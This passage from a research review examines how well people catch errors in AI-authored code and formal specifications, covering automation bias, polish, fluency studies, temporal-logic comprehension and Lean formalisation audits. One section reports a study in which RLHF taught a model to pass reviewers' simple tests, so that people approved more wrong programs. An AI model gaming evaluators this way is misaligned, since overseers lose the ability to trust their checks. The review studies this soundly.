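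In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 at work. The study is mostly about developers checking code from their own assistants. Of those surveyed, only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line before running the code, 44.8% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away.

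Almost all respondents (99.1%) had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. This is weak evidence about AI in particular, since most developers have probably accepted a colleague's buggy code too. The correlations are more informative. Respondents who read more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (correlation −0.53) and were less inclined to accept code because it "looks right" (−0.68). These are self-reports collected only once, so they don't establish that careful reading prevented the bugs.

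About one in ten developers with up to seven years' experience said they read every line thoroughly, compared with about half of those with eight or more. Latif and colleagues found that developers also considered the price of further AI use when deciding what to accept, so some may have accepted code they had doubts about to avoid paying for another attempt.

### Overload or automation bias?

Automation bias can affect a reviewer who has plenty of time, but an overloaded reviewer can miss faults without trusting AI at all. Someone with ten hours a week for review can spend 30 minutes on each of 20 pull requests, but only ten minutes on each of 60. With 60, they would probably catch a smaller share of the faults, even if colleagues had written all the code.

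Both let faults through, and so does a missing rationale, but they respond to different changes:

| Cause | If the reviewer had more time | If a colleague had written the same code | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Catches more faults | Misses just as many | Fewer or smaller changes, more reviewers |
| Automation bias | Little change | Catches more faults | Getting reviewers to seek contrary evidence |
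| Missing rationale | Some improvement | Catches more if the colleague explains the purpose | A written account of what the change should do |

The GitHub records fit more than one of these causes. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second, which suggests a growing backlog. But approvals of human-authored requests fell, and they should have risen too if overload had made people approve everything. Those requests may have become harder to review or lower in quality over the same months, so this is only weak evidence against overload.

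Overload can also cause automation bias. In the 1993 engine-monitoring experiment, participants neglected a reliable system only when they had other tasks. A reviewer with a long queue may likewise save time by checking less of what is usually fine.

A remedy for one cause can do little for another, or make it worse. Telling an overloaded team to be more suspicious of AI adds work without adding time. Blocking every AI-authored change that leaves some doubt, as 43.9% of the survey's respondents said they would, could lengthen the review queue further. Extra reviewers would shorten the queue, but they might miss the same faults if they all trusted the AI too much.

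## Does polished work hide its errors from reviewers?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time and no special trust in AI could miss more errors in AI-authored work because it looks better than it is. Tidy names, clear comments and a consistent structure used to take effort, so they were some evidence of a careful author. An AI system can add them to faulty code as easily as to correct code. This could mislead even a reviewer who doesn't know that an AI wrote the work, so the problem is separate from the effect of an authorship label. Studies suggest that polish makes people rate code more highly and use more of it, but few have counted the errors people miss as a result.

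### Do statements seem truer when they are easy to read?

Psychologists have tested fluency by changing how easy a sentence is to see. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) had 229 students judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", shown on a white background in colours that were either easy or harder to read. The students called the easily read statements true more often than chance, while their answers to the others were at chance level. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

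The usual explanation is that people learn from experience that information they can process easily (fluent information) tends to be true. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* applies this to repetition, which also makes statements seem truer. If people learn the association, they should be able to unlearn it. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, trained people to associate fluency with falsehood, and found this harder to do when the fluency came from repetition than from colour contrast.

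*Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2024) reports two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. After combining these results with those of the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the colour effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

A well-organised function may also be evidence that its author took care, whereas the colour of a sentence is unrelated to who wrote it. Polish could therefore influence a code reviewer much more than colour influenced these students, and with better reason.

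### Does hard-to-read text make people more careful?

If people were careless because a text was easy to read, making it harder to read might make them more careful. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported this effect in 2007, after giving 40 Princeton students three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 of the three on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in a normal font.

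Later experiments did not support the claim. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 replication attempts, for a total of more than 7,300 people. Participants averaged 1.43 correct answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the difficult one. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the difficult font to 0.05 more, which rules out anything close to the original effect.

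The original result came entirely from one of the three problems, which only 4 of the 20 students with the normal font solved. About half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the normal-font group had probably just done unusually badly. Meyer and colleagues also found no benefit among people with higher cognitive ability. The difficult font slowed people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53, but didn't improve their answers.

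Other reasoning tasks gave similar results. Meyer and colleagues list five attempts to replicate the effect on syllogisms, four of which failed. Their own attempt, which used a trick question about Moses and the Ark, also failed. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, later found no benefit, regardless of people's skill with numbers. In *Demotivated, but still attentive*, a study of longer texts, a hard-to-read font changed neither comprehension nor how often people's minds wandered, but it reduced their motivation.

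A team therefore has little reason to make AI-authored code hard to read. Reviewers would probably take longer without finding more faults, and unclear names could make some faults harder to see.

### Do comments make people readier to use AI-generated code?

Many developers believe that polished code makes them less careful. Agarwal and colleagues analyzed articles and online discussions in which some writers said that reviewers read clean, idiomatic code less closely before approving it. Others said they compensated by being suspicious of AI-generated code, especially after seeing its quality vary from one attempt to the next.

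*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) tests part of this idea with an experiment on code comments. The researchers asked 173 programmers to solve one of five JavaScript exercises, first alone and then with a solution from GPT-4. They told everyone that an AI had written the solution, but gave only some participants a version with comments. Participants could copy all, some or none of the AI's solution into their own answer. The researchers then measured how similar each final answer was to the AI's code, ignoring comments.

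When the AI's code had comments, programmers submitted code that was closer to it, by about a third of a standard deviation (0.336, p = 0.027). The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.63, so the effect could be very small or quite large. GPT-4 wrote the versions with and without comments in response to different instructions, so the code itself may also have differed.

Li and colleagues concluded that comments increased adoption regardless of expertise, because the estimated effect of comments barely changed as expertise rose (−0.015, p = 0.92). But those figures imply a standard error of about 0.15, so the effect could be about 0.3 larger or smaller for a programmer one standard deviation more expert than average. That difference is nearly as large as the effect itself. They found no evidence that expertise protects people from the influence of comments, but their experiment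 could easily have missed some protection.

All the AI-generated solutions were correct, so the experiment could not show whether comments hide errors. Using more of the solutions was often a good decision, and the comments may have helped people understand the code.

In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts*, Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) showed 91 people answers on an imitation of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. People rated code with comments as more helpful. This, too, measures appeal rather than missed errors. Earlier work that Li and colleagues cite is more worrying, because it found that comments made code seem easier to read even when the comments were poor.

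A comment can also correctly describe what the code should do when the code doesn't do it. The insecure function from the folder task, which accepted any path starting with "/safedir", might have had the comment "Only allow files inside /safedir". A reviewer who relied on that comment would have missed the paths that lead out of the folder. The comment also wouldn't explain why the author chose that method, so reviewers would still lack the design rationale that they often find missing from AI-authored changes.

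### Errors without the usual warning signs

Reviewers may also miss errors because the code lacks the mistakes they usually look for. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an experiment that did count missed errors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Ten students with Python experience judged programs that a small model had written before or after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run their own tests, and did not know which version had written it.

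In a pilot study, the researchers found that people mostly judged programs by running two or three simple tests. To imitate this, they trained the model by rewarding it whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for an exercise. After training, the model solved hardly any more of the exercises, but students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often. On exercises that the model got wrong both before and after training, students approved the later program 18.3 percentage points more often.

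The later programs were less readable, so a tidier appearance doesn't explain the result. They contained fewer of the common errors that people check for, and wrong programs could pass all the tests a student wrote. Trust in AI doesn't explain the increase either, because an AI had written the programs in both conditions. The same problem could arise with a human author who learned what a particular reviewer checks.

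The evidence from written answers is weaker. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) reported that people evaluating chatbots' answers relied more on fluency and form as the tasks became denser, and let some well-written errors pass. The researchers changed the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so the study can't show that density or fluency caused people to miss errors.

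### Experts' ratings of an AI-written API specification

An application programming interface (API) is a set of operations that one program offers to others, and its specification lists those operations and the format of the data they exchange. In *The Perfection Paradox*, Ahmad, Macvean and colleagues (2026) asked 16 experts to rate three API specifications for a children's social media platform. Professional engineers had written two of them, and a version of GPT-4o trained on Google's API design rules had written the other. The experts did not know which one the model had written.

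They rated 11 aspects of each specification from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The AI-written one had the highest average on ten and tied with one of the others on the eleventh. These are some of the averages:

| Aspect | AI-written | First human-written | Second human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3.50 | 3.06 | 3.13 |
| Ease of exploring and understanding it | 3.75 | 3.06 | 2.69 |
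| Meeting the requirements | 3.19 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| Amount of work per step | 3.19 | 3.06 | 3.19 |

When the experts then had to pick out the AI-written specification, only three of the 16 succeeded. This result is consistent with guessing, although Ahmad and colleagues describe it as significantly worse than chance. If 16 people guessed among three options, about five would be right on average, and there is about a 17% chance that three or fewer would be.

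Several experts who chose wrongly had taken the specification's consistency as evidence of an experienced human designer. One said it read "like someone determined not to repeat mistakes". Some who chose correctly thought it was "too elegant". The same feature could therefore suggest either a human or an AI author.

The platform was supposed to support parental monitoring, but the AI-written specification gave parents no way to block categories of content or limit which accounts their children could follow. One expert also objected that the specification handled "likes" and comments in the same simple way, although large systems often need stronger guarantees for comments.

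Ahmad and colleagues argue that the polish created an "illusion of correctness" that made such problems harder to criticise. Their study doesn't establish this, because they planted no faults and did not report how many experts noticed each gap. Experts raised some of the design problems themselves. They also scored the human-written specifications lower on meeting the requirements, so the AI's higher ratings may have been deserved.

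An API specification is a design document. It can list an operation for blocking an account without stating what blocking must achieve, whereas a formal specification would state, for example, that a blocked account can never message the child. The experts judged whether a design was complete and convenient, so their ratings are only indirect evidence about how people read logical formulas.

### When polish stops being a useful sign

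Reviewers can underestimate the risk in AI-authored work just by relying on a rule that used to be right. Suppose that one submission in five is faulty, whoever wrote it. Human authors polish 70% of their correct submissions but only 30% of their faulty ones, perhaps because careful people do both things well. An AI polishes 95% of both. The share of polished work that is faulty is

f × b / [f × b + (1 − f) × g]

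where f is the share of all submissions that are faulty, b is the share of faulty ones that are polished, and g is the share of correct ones that are polished. For every 1,000 submissions, this gives:

| Author | Polished and correct | Polished and faulty | Share of polished work that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 560 | 60 | 9.7% |
| AI | 760 | 190 | 20% |

A reviewer who has learned from colleagues' work that about 10% of polished submissions are faulty will underestimate the risk by half if 20% of the AI's are. The reviewer can make this mistake without trusting the AI more than human authors, or even knowing that an AI wrote the work.

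If polish determines how closely the reviewer reads, the mistake affects how many faults get through. Suppose a close reading catches 80% of faults and a quick one 40%, and the reviewer reads only unpolished work closely. The reviewer would catch 136 of the 200 faults in the human-authored submissions (68%) but only 84 of the 200 in the AI-authored ones (42%). The AI's work would also seem easier to review, because only 50 AI-authored submissions would get a close reading, compared with 380 human-authored ones.

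The result depends on the AI being wrong as often as people are. If only one in ten of its submissions were faulty, about 10% of its polished work would be faulty, and the reviewer's old estimate would happen to be right. The reviewer would still catch only 42% of the AI's faults, but would miss 58 per thousand submissions, fewer than the 64 per thousand missed in colleagues' work.

#### Cover letters and scientific papers

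Good writing has already become a less reliable sign of quality elsewhere. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models became common, applicants who tailored their proposals to the job were more likely to complete it successfully if hired. Employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring about as much as a $26 lower price. Once language models were common, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion, and employers would pay much less for it.

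Employers on the same site adjusted quickly. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after the site introduced a tool that writes cover letters, the correlation between tailoring and the chance that an employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%, starting in the first month. The drop was larger among experienced employers and also occurred for letters written without the tool. Employers gave more weight to applicants' past ratings instead.

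*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million preprints, which are papers posted before publication. Among preprints written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue, but among preprints that showed signs of AI assistance, those with more complex prose were less likely to be. The study is observational, and its AI-detection software makes mistakes.

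Kusumegi and colleagues interpret the reversal as a sign that complex AI-generated prose often disguises weak research. But they measured quality mainly by whether a paper passed peer review. If complex prose had fooled most of the reviewers, the papers with more of it should have passed more often, so on average it seems not to have fooled them.

Code reviewers might adapt in the same way, although they often learn about a missed fault late or never. They might also start relying on the author's reputation, as the employers did. That could cause other errors, since the Microsoft engineers in Butler and colleagues' experiment rated the same code more highly when its supposed author had a senior title.

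### How could an experiment separate polish from automation bias?

An experiment could give reviewers the same faulty code in a polished and a rough version, and label each version as an AI's or a colleague's work. The two explanations predict different changes in the catch rate:

| Cause | Polished instead of rough code, same label | AI label instead of a colleague's, same code |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading polish | Falls under both labels | No change |
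| Automation bias | No change | Falls for both versions |

Both causes could operate together, or the label could change the effect of polish. According to *The Trajectory of Truth*, a study of why repeated statements seem true, people may discount how easy something is to read when they can see where that ease comes from. A reviewer who knows that an AI wrote the code might likewise think that its neat comments are no evidence that it is correct. Reviewers would then catch more errors in polished code when it is labeled as AI-written, which is the opposite of the effect expected from automation bias.

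None of the experiments described so far varied both the polish and the authorship label of faulty code. Li and colleagues varied the comments but told everyone that an AI had written the code. The labelling experiments mostly kept the code the same and changed its supposed author. Even if both sets of results were conclusive, they couldn't show how the effects of polish and labelling combine.

The experiment would also need correct code in both versions, to measure false alarms as well as detected errors. Better names and comments might make reviewers more willing to approve any code while also helping them tell correct code from incorrect code. The two versions would have to be equally complex, because Singh and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong revisions when code was complex.

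Feedback could then show whether reviewers were relying on an outdated rule. The researchers could give them a set in which polished and rough code were equally likely to contain faults, and tell them after each decision whether the code was faulty. Reviewers who had treated polish as evidence of quality should gradually stop doing so, whichever author the label named. If they still missed more faults in polished code after learning that polish didn't predict correctness, a more likely cause would be that polished code is easier to read.

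## How well do people catch errors in formal specifications that people wrote?

In the most direct experiment on this question, people judged only 45% of short specifications correctly, slightly less than if they had approved every one. Other studies have found that readers trained in logic misread simple formulas, and expert mathematicians have overlooked mistakes in theorem statements they wrote and reviewed by hand. People would therefore miss many errors in AI-authored specifications even if AI authorship didn't change how they read them.

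### Does the robot always win?

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people to check rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The robot had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding opponents, who never moved. The researchers recruited participants from a pool of volunteers from the general public and by emailing formal-methods research groups. Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods.

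The rules were in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical measurements to operators such as G and F. For example, F[0,20](at flag) means that the robot is at the flag at some point in the next 20 steps. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, and they had three possible answers. The examples in this table are simplified and assume that there are no opponents:

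| Answer | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Every plan that obeys the rules wins | Reach the flag, then return home |
| Invalid: no plan | No plan can obey the rules | Reach the flag, but never leave home |
| Invalid: can lose | At least one plan obeys the rules and loses | Be at the flag at some point and at home at some point |

The last example looks like the first, but a robot that starts at home meets the second condition before it moves, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. In symbols, the faulty rule is F(flag) ∧ F(home), and the correct one is F(flag ∧ F(home)).

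Each participant judged 30 of 60 specifications and earned 67 cents for every correct answer. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 62 participants, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 40% to 50%, which is above the roughly 33% expected from choosing at random among the three answers. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

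Unfamiliar symbols don't fully explain the low scores. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy. The specifications were also short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

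Participants were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so their confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they were right. Those who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28), but the 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong. A team that asked for a second opinion only when an expert felt unsure would probably miss many of the expert's mistakes.

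Researchers often describe temporal logic specifications as easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, and none had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors.

### A bias towards accepting

Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications (a difference of 0.82 standard deviations) and wrong more often than right about those that allowed a loss (1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. The errors on specifications that allowed a loss show a bias only because participants did much better on valid ones. Someone guessing among three answers would be wrong most of the time, and equally often, on both kinds.

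People probably flagged more of the faulty specifications as invalid than they classified correctly. If a participant answered "no plan" when the right answer was "can lose", the researchers counted the answer as incorrect, even though the participant had noticed that something was wrong.

People could show this bias without being especially trusting. To establish that a specification is valid, they have to consider every plan it allows, while a single losing plan is enough to show that it is faulty. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped. Suppose that one in ten of the allowed plans loses and that a reader imagines a few of them at random. The chance of missing the problem is

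0.9ⁿ

where n is the number of plans the reader imagines. It is 73% for three plans and still 35% for ten. The same reader would approve every valid specification, and so would appear to understand valid specifications perfectly. Code reviewers who run only a few simple tests have the same difficulty.

The researchers created these specifications for the experiment, so the rate at which people accept faulty ones is part of the baseline for human-written work. To show that AI authorship makes people less careful, an experiment would have to find that they accept faulty AI-written specifications more often than faulty human-written ones.

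### Does showing your work help?

Siu and four new co-authors then tested whether people would do better if they had to produce examples (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*). They recruited 55 people for a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent. Each person judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols. This time the only possible answers were valid and invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

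A control group just answered "valid" or "invalid". The other participants had to draw routes for the robot before answering. They needed three winning routes that obeyed the rules to answer "valid", or one losing route that obeyed the rules to answer "invalid". Some of them also received automatic feedback and could not submit a route that broke the rules.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
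|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time taken. These figures exclude eight people whom the researchers judged to have given up and four who thought aloud during the task. With only about 15 people left in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between the feedback group and the control group runs from about 6 points worse to 16 points better, so drawing routes could still help by a useful amount.

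The overall average of 65% is also less of an improvement on the first experiment than it seems, because there were fewer answers to choose from. If people either know the answer or guess evenly among k options, the share they know is

(accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

This gives 18% for the first experiment and 30% for the second. The comparison is rough because people don't guess that evenly and the two groups of participants differed.

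The routes help explain why the extra work achieved so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rules. People who wrongly approved a faulty specification were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules than people who rightly rejected one. Some participants therefore understood the rules well enough to follow them but never found a losing route that the rules allowed, while others reached the right verdict with a losing route that the rules prohibited.

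One participant used a more promising approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. In effect, the participant was searching for a counterexample instead of trying to confirm that the robot can win.

The bias towards accepting specifications did not clearly recur in the second experiment, where a specification's validity did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. This is some evidence against a general bias, but the second experiment was smaller, and at least half the participants had to look for examples before answering.

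In both experiments, the intention was that the robot should win, which is easy to state and which a computer could have checked automatically. Hurley and colleagues used it to stand in for intentions that are hard to write down, such as "complete the task safely", because they couldn't have scored answers about those. Reviewers of real specifications may know the system better than these participants knew the game, but they often have a vaguer idea of what counts as success.

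### Misreading temporal logic

People have to understand a formula before they can search for a counterexample. Greenman and colleagues began studying how well people understand formulas after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed the mistake.

After a first round with 90 students to find common mistakes, researchers gave short questions to three more groups. In some questions, people translated a formula into English, which is roughly what a reviewer does, and in others they wrote a formula from an English sentence, as an author does.

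| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| Students on a logic course (57 enrolled) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

People were better at reading formulas than writing them, which is encouraging for review. But these formulas had only a few operators each, and real specifications can combine dozens of such formulas.

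Many of the errors concerned "until". The formula Red U Green, about a panel of coloured lights, means that green comes on at some point and that red stays on until then. Here are two runs of the panel:

| Run | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 onwards | Does Red U Green hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | Red | Red | Red | No |
| B | Red | Red | Red and green | Red | Yes |

In run A, red stays on forever but green never comes on, so the formula fails. Many people thought it would hold because they read the formula as "red stays on unless green comes on". Half of the students in the larger group made this mistake at least once when translating formulas, as did nine of the 11 who thought aloud. In run B, the formula holds because red was on in every state before green appeared. Some people thought it failed because they expected red to go off when green came on, as in ordinary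 English, but the formula doesn't require that.

A reviewer is unlikely to catch an error if they share the author's misconception. Asked to write "the red light is on in exactly one state", several people, including some of the researchers, gave a formula equivalent to

F(Red ∧ X(G(¬Red)))

The formula requires a state in which red is on and after which it never comes on again. If red is on in state 1, off in state 2, on in state 3 and off from then on, state 3 meets this requirement, even though red has been on twice. Whoever wrote the formula seems to have assumed that F refers to the first red state, when it can refer to any red state. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

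Siu and colleagues reanalysed the questions in which Greenman's participants had to decide whether a particular run satisfied a formula. These participants did better than those in the capture-the-flag experiment, but seemed to find it harder to recognise runs that broke the formula than runs that satisfied it. The evidence is fairly weak, because in all but one round people were right about runs that broke the formula significantly more often than they were wrong.

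Greenman's participants answered abstract questions without the software that engineers normally use to test formulas. That software can reveal some errors by producing unexpected runs, but it can't help when the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

### How people read Z

Earlier researchers found similar problems with Z, a specification language based on set theory and logic. *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998) tested whether people make the same mistakes in formal logic that they make with words such as "if" and "not". *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot) describes experiments with 120 people who knew Z and had training in logic, including 22 computing professionals. On average, they had used Z for more than four years.

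One of the experiments tested what people conclude from a rule of the form "if p, then q". Participants chose from four possible conclusions, had no time limit and worked unsupervised.

| Also given | Correct conclusion | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| p | q | 98% |
| not q | not p | 83% |
| q | Nothing follows about p | 85% |
| not p | Nothing follows about q | 73% |

Participants did worse than average on some versions of the third problem, where up to 45% wrongly concluded that p was true. One version gave the rule that if a nuclear reactor's temperature exceeds the maximum, the program must not report the status as "Ok". Participants learned that the status was not "Ok" and had to decide what this implied about the temperature. It implies nothing, because the program may report a problem for another reason.

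The mistake could easily affect a review. A program that never reports "Ok" satisfies the reactor rule, even if the temperature is always normal. A reviewer who reads the rule in both directions would think it also prohibits these false alarms, and so would not notice that the specification has no rule against them.

People who had used Z for longer gave more correct answers (a correlation of 0.41). But several people often made the same mistake, and in a pilot study every participant made the same error when translating one simple piece of a specification into English. Vinter and colleagues warn that a project team could overlook such errors in peer review. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of faults would together miss only 9% if their mistakes were independent, but still 30% if they always missed the same faults.

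Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students under more favourable conditions. The students were in the last third of a course on Z and had no time pressure. They correctly answered 89% of the questions about symbols and 79% of those about "if" rules, but only 66% when one rule contained another. They did worst, at 63%, on incomplete operations, such as one whose conditions did not cover every situation. Reviewers particularly need to notice this kind of gap, because an incomplete specification can look correct line by line.

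All of these studies tested whether people understood a specification. None asked people to compare it with a separate account of what its author wanted, which is a further step in review where people can also miss errors.

### Mistakes that expert mathematicians missed

Experts with plenty of time and a clear source to compare against should do better. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) provide the best available evidence in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They took the main results of 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal and wrote them in Lean by hand over ten months. They then reviewed every statement in depth for missing hypotheses, incorrect edge cases and differences from the paper. The team included mathematicians from several fields with experience of Lean.

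After this review, they had two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, audit every file, and they checked the findings themselves.

| Result of the audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing of mathematical significance | 32 |
| Mistake in the formal statement | 11 |
| Assumption missing from the published paper | 7 |

After careful human review, 22% of the papers still had a mistake in their formalisation, which the team fixed before releasing the collection. The statements were not unusually hard to write in Lean, since Mathlib already contained all the definitions needed for 36 of the 50 papers.

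The seven missing assumptions were mostly trivial, but without them the published theorems were false as written. One theorem puts an upper bound on a probability that is always greater than zero. The bound has a factor of log ℓ, so it is zero when ℓ = 1, and the theorem needs the assumption that ℓ is at least 2. The paper doesn't state this assumption, presumably because the case ℓ = 1 seemed too trivial to mention. A reviewer who checked only that the Lean statement matched the paper would have approved the false statement.

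*Formal Conjectures*, the collection started at Google DeepMind, has had similar problems. Its maintainers audited 100 statements that had passed mandatory human review and found that at least 14 did not faithfully express their source. Seven of these differed in minor ways and were still reasonable problems, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. An automatic prover might expose the unprovable statements by failing or by finding a disproof, but it could prove a weakened statement without anyone noticing the error.

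The mistakes can be very small. In one statement, a misplaced bracket changed a claim about the long-run behaviour of the ratio f(n)/n into one about the long-run behaviour of the proposition "f(n)/n is infinite". Lean accepted both versions as well formed.

### What do these counts show about catch rates?

The audits show how many mistakes remained after review, but a catch rate also depends on how many the reviewers caught. Browning and colleagues do not report how many mistakes their own review fixed before the audit. With 11 mistakes missed, the catch rate would be 50% if the review fixed 11 and 90% if it fixed 99. The number missed is also uncertain, because one paper can contain several mistakes and the AI models may have overlooked some, although nobody had found any more by October 2026.

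The number of repairs to a collection is even harder to interpret. According to Browning and colleagues, the *Formal Conjectures* repository had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations by 2 October 2026, when it contained 3,604 statements, or about 14 fixes per 100 statements. But the *Formal Conjectures* paper counts 291 fixed misformalizations and 7,559 statements, or about 4 per 100. Its statement count includes almost 3,000 supporting statements, such as simple tests of definitions, but leaving these out does not fully explain the difference.

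Neither ratio is the share of faulty statements, because some statements needed several fixes and correcting one shared definition can repair many statements at once. The number of fixes also depends on how thoroughly people search for errors. A project that runs automatic provers over its whole collection will find more mistakes than one that doesn't, even if its reviewers are just as good.

Of the 291 misformalizations, 39 came from faults in the source rather than from the person who wrote the formal statement: a missing convention, a copying error or incorrect mathematics. Comparing the Lean text with the source would not necessarily have revealed these faults, so they are weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the Lean text.

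Many recent *Formal Conjectures* submissions involved AI tools, so its counts also aren't a purely human baseline. The *Annals* statements are a better baseline because people wrote and reviewed all of them before any AI audit. Expert review still left mistakes in about a fifth of them. The data don't show how often reviewers questioned correct statements, so we can't tell whether reviewers had trouble recognizing mistakes or were reluctant to question statements.

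In their experiment with planted faults, Siu and colleagues knew which specifications were faulty, but most of their participants were not experts, and half of the specifications were invalid. Faults were probably less common in the mathematical collections, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. To measure how often experts catch errors, researchers would need to give specialists a realistic mixture of correct and faulty statements, supply the intended meaning separately, and record every verdict before anyone repaired the errors.

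## Are AI-written specifications reviewed less carefully than human-written ones?

There appears to be no published experiment that tests this directly by varying who wrote a formal specification, or who reviewers think wrote it, and counting the faults they miss. In a few studies, people who judged AI-written specifications often disagreed and sometimes passed faulty ones. Without a comparison to human-written specifications, these studies can't show whether the same people would have checked a person's work more carefully.

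### How reliably do people judge AI-written Lean statements?

The closest evidence comes from an audit by Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*. They had AI systems, including Harmonic's Aristotle, translate 227 theorem statements from four university textbooks into Lean. Three reviewers with graduate training in mathematics or computer science then scored Aristotle's translations of 59 randomly chosen statements from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the original. A score of 9 or 10 counted as a pass.

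The researchers also used an automatic test, which a translation passed if it compiled (Lean accepted it as well formed) and two language models each gave it at least 9. Of the 46 translations that passed this test, a majority of the human reviewers passed 44. All three reviewers graded 44 of the 46, but all three passed only 32 of those (73%).

Some disagreements were about interpretation. One exercise is to prove that a map between groups is injective (it never sends two different elements to the same place) and a homomorphism (it preserves the group structure). The Lean version states only the first property, because Mathlib's definition of the map already guarantees the second. The reviewers gave it 7, 10 and 6, and it is defensible either to accept the omission or to mark it down.

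Another translation, about infinite series, was wrong. The textbook required only ordinary convergence, but the translation used a Lean condition called HasSum, which for real numbers requires absolute convergence, meaning the series must converge even if every term is made positive. The translation therefore doesn't cover a series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which converges but not absolutely. Two of the three reviewers gave the translation full marks, and both language models passed it. A later check in Lean exposed the mismatch. The reviewer who rejected the translation was the only one who reported using no help from language models, though a single case can't show that this mattered.

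The same people also judged a harder set of 67 translations by the researchers' own AI agent, all of which had compiled but failed the automatic test. The majority rejected 54 and passed 13. Later checks in Lean showed that at least two of the 13 were unfaithful. One had dropped the condition a ≤ b, without which the theorem is false. The other required a group to have the same structure as a number system in which zero has no inverse. This is impossible because every element of a group has an inverse.

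| Reviewer | Passed in the harder set | Passed among Aristotle's translations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 22 of 67 (33%) | 36 of 58 (62%) |
| Second | 18 of 67 (27%) | 51 of 59 (86%) |
| Third | 8 of 62 (13%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |

The first reviewer was the most lenient on the harder set and the strictest on Aristotle's translations, so the reviewers differed in more than how trusting they were. The majority passed only 13 translations and the first reviewer passed 22, so the first reviewer must have passed at least nine of the 54 translations that the majority rejected.

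These reviewers clearly didn't treat Lean's acceptance as proof of faithfulness, since they rejected most of a set in which everything had compiled. But judging faithfulness was their whole task, and two of the three had co-written the paper. A busy engineer approving a specification might behave differently.

### Comparisons with human-written specifications

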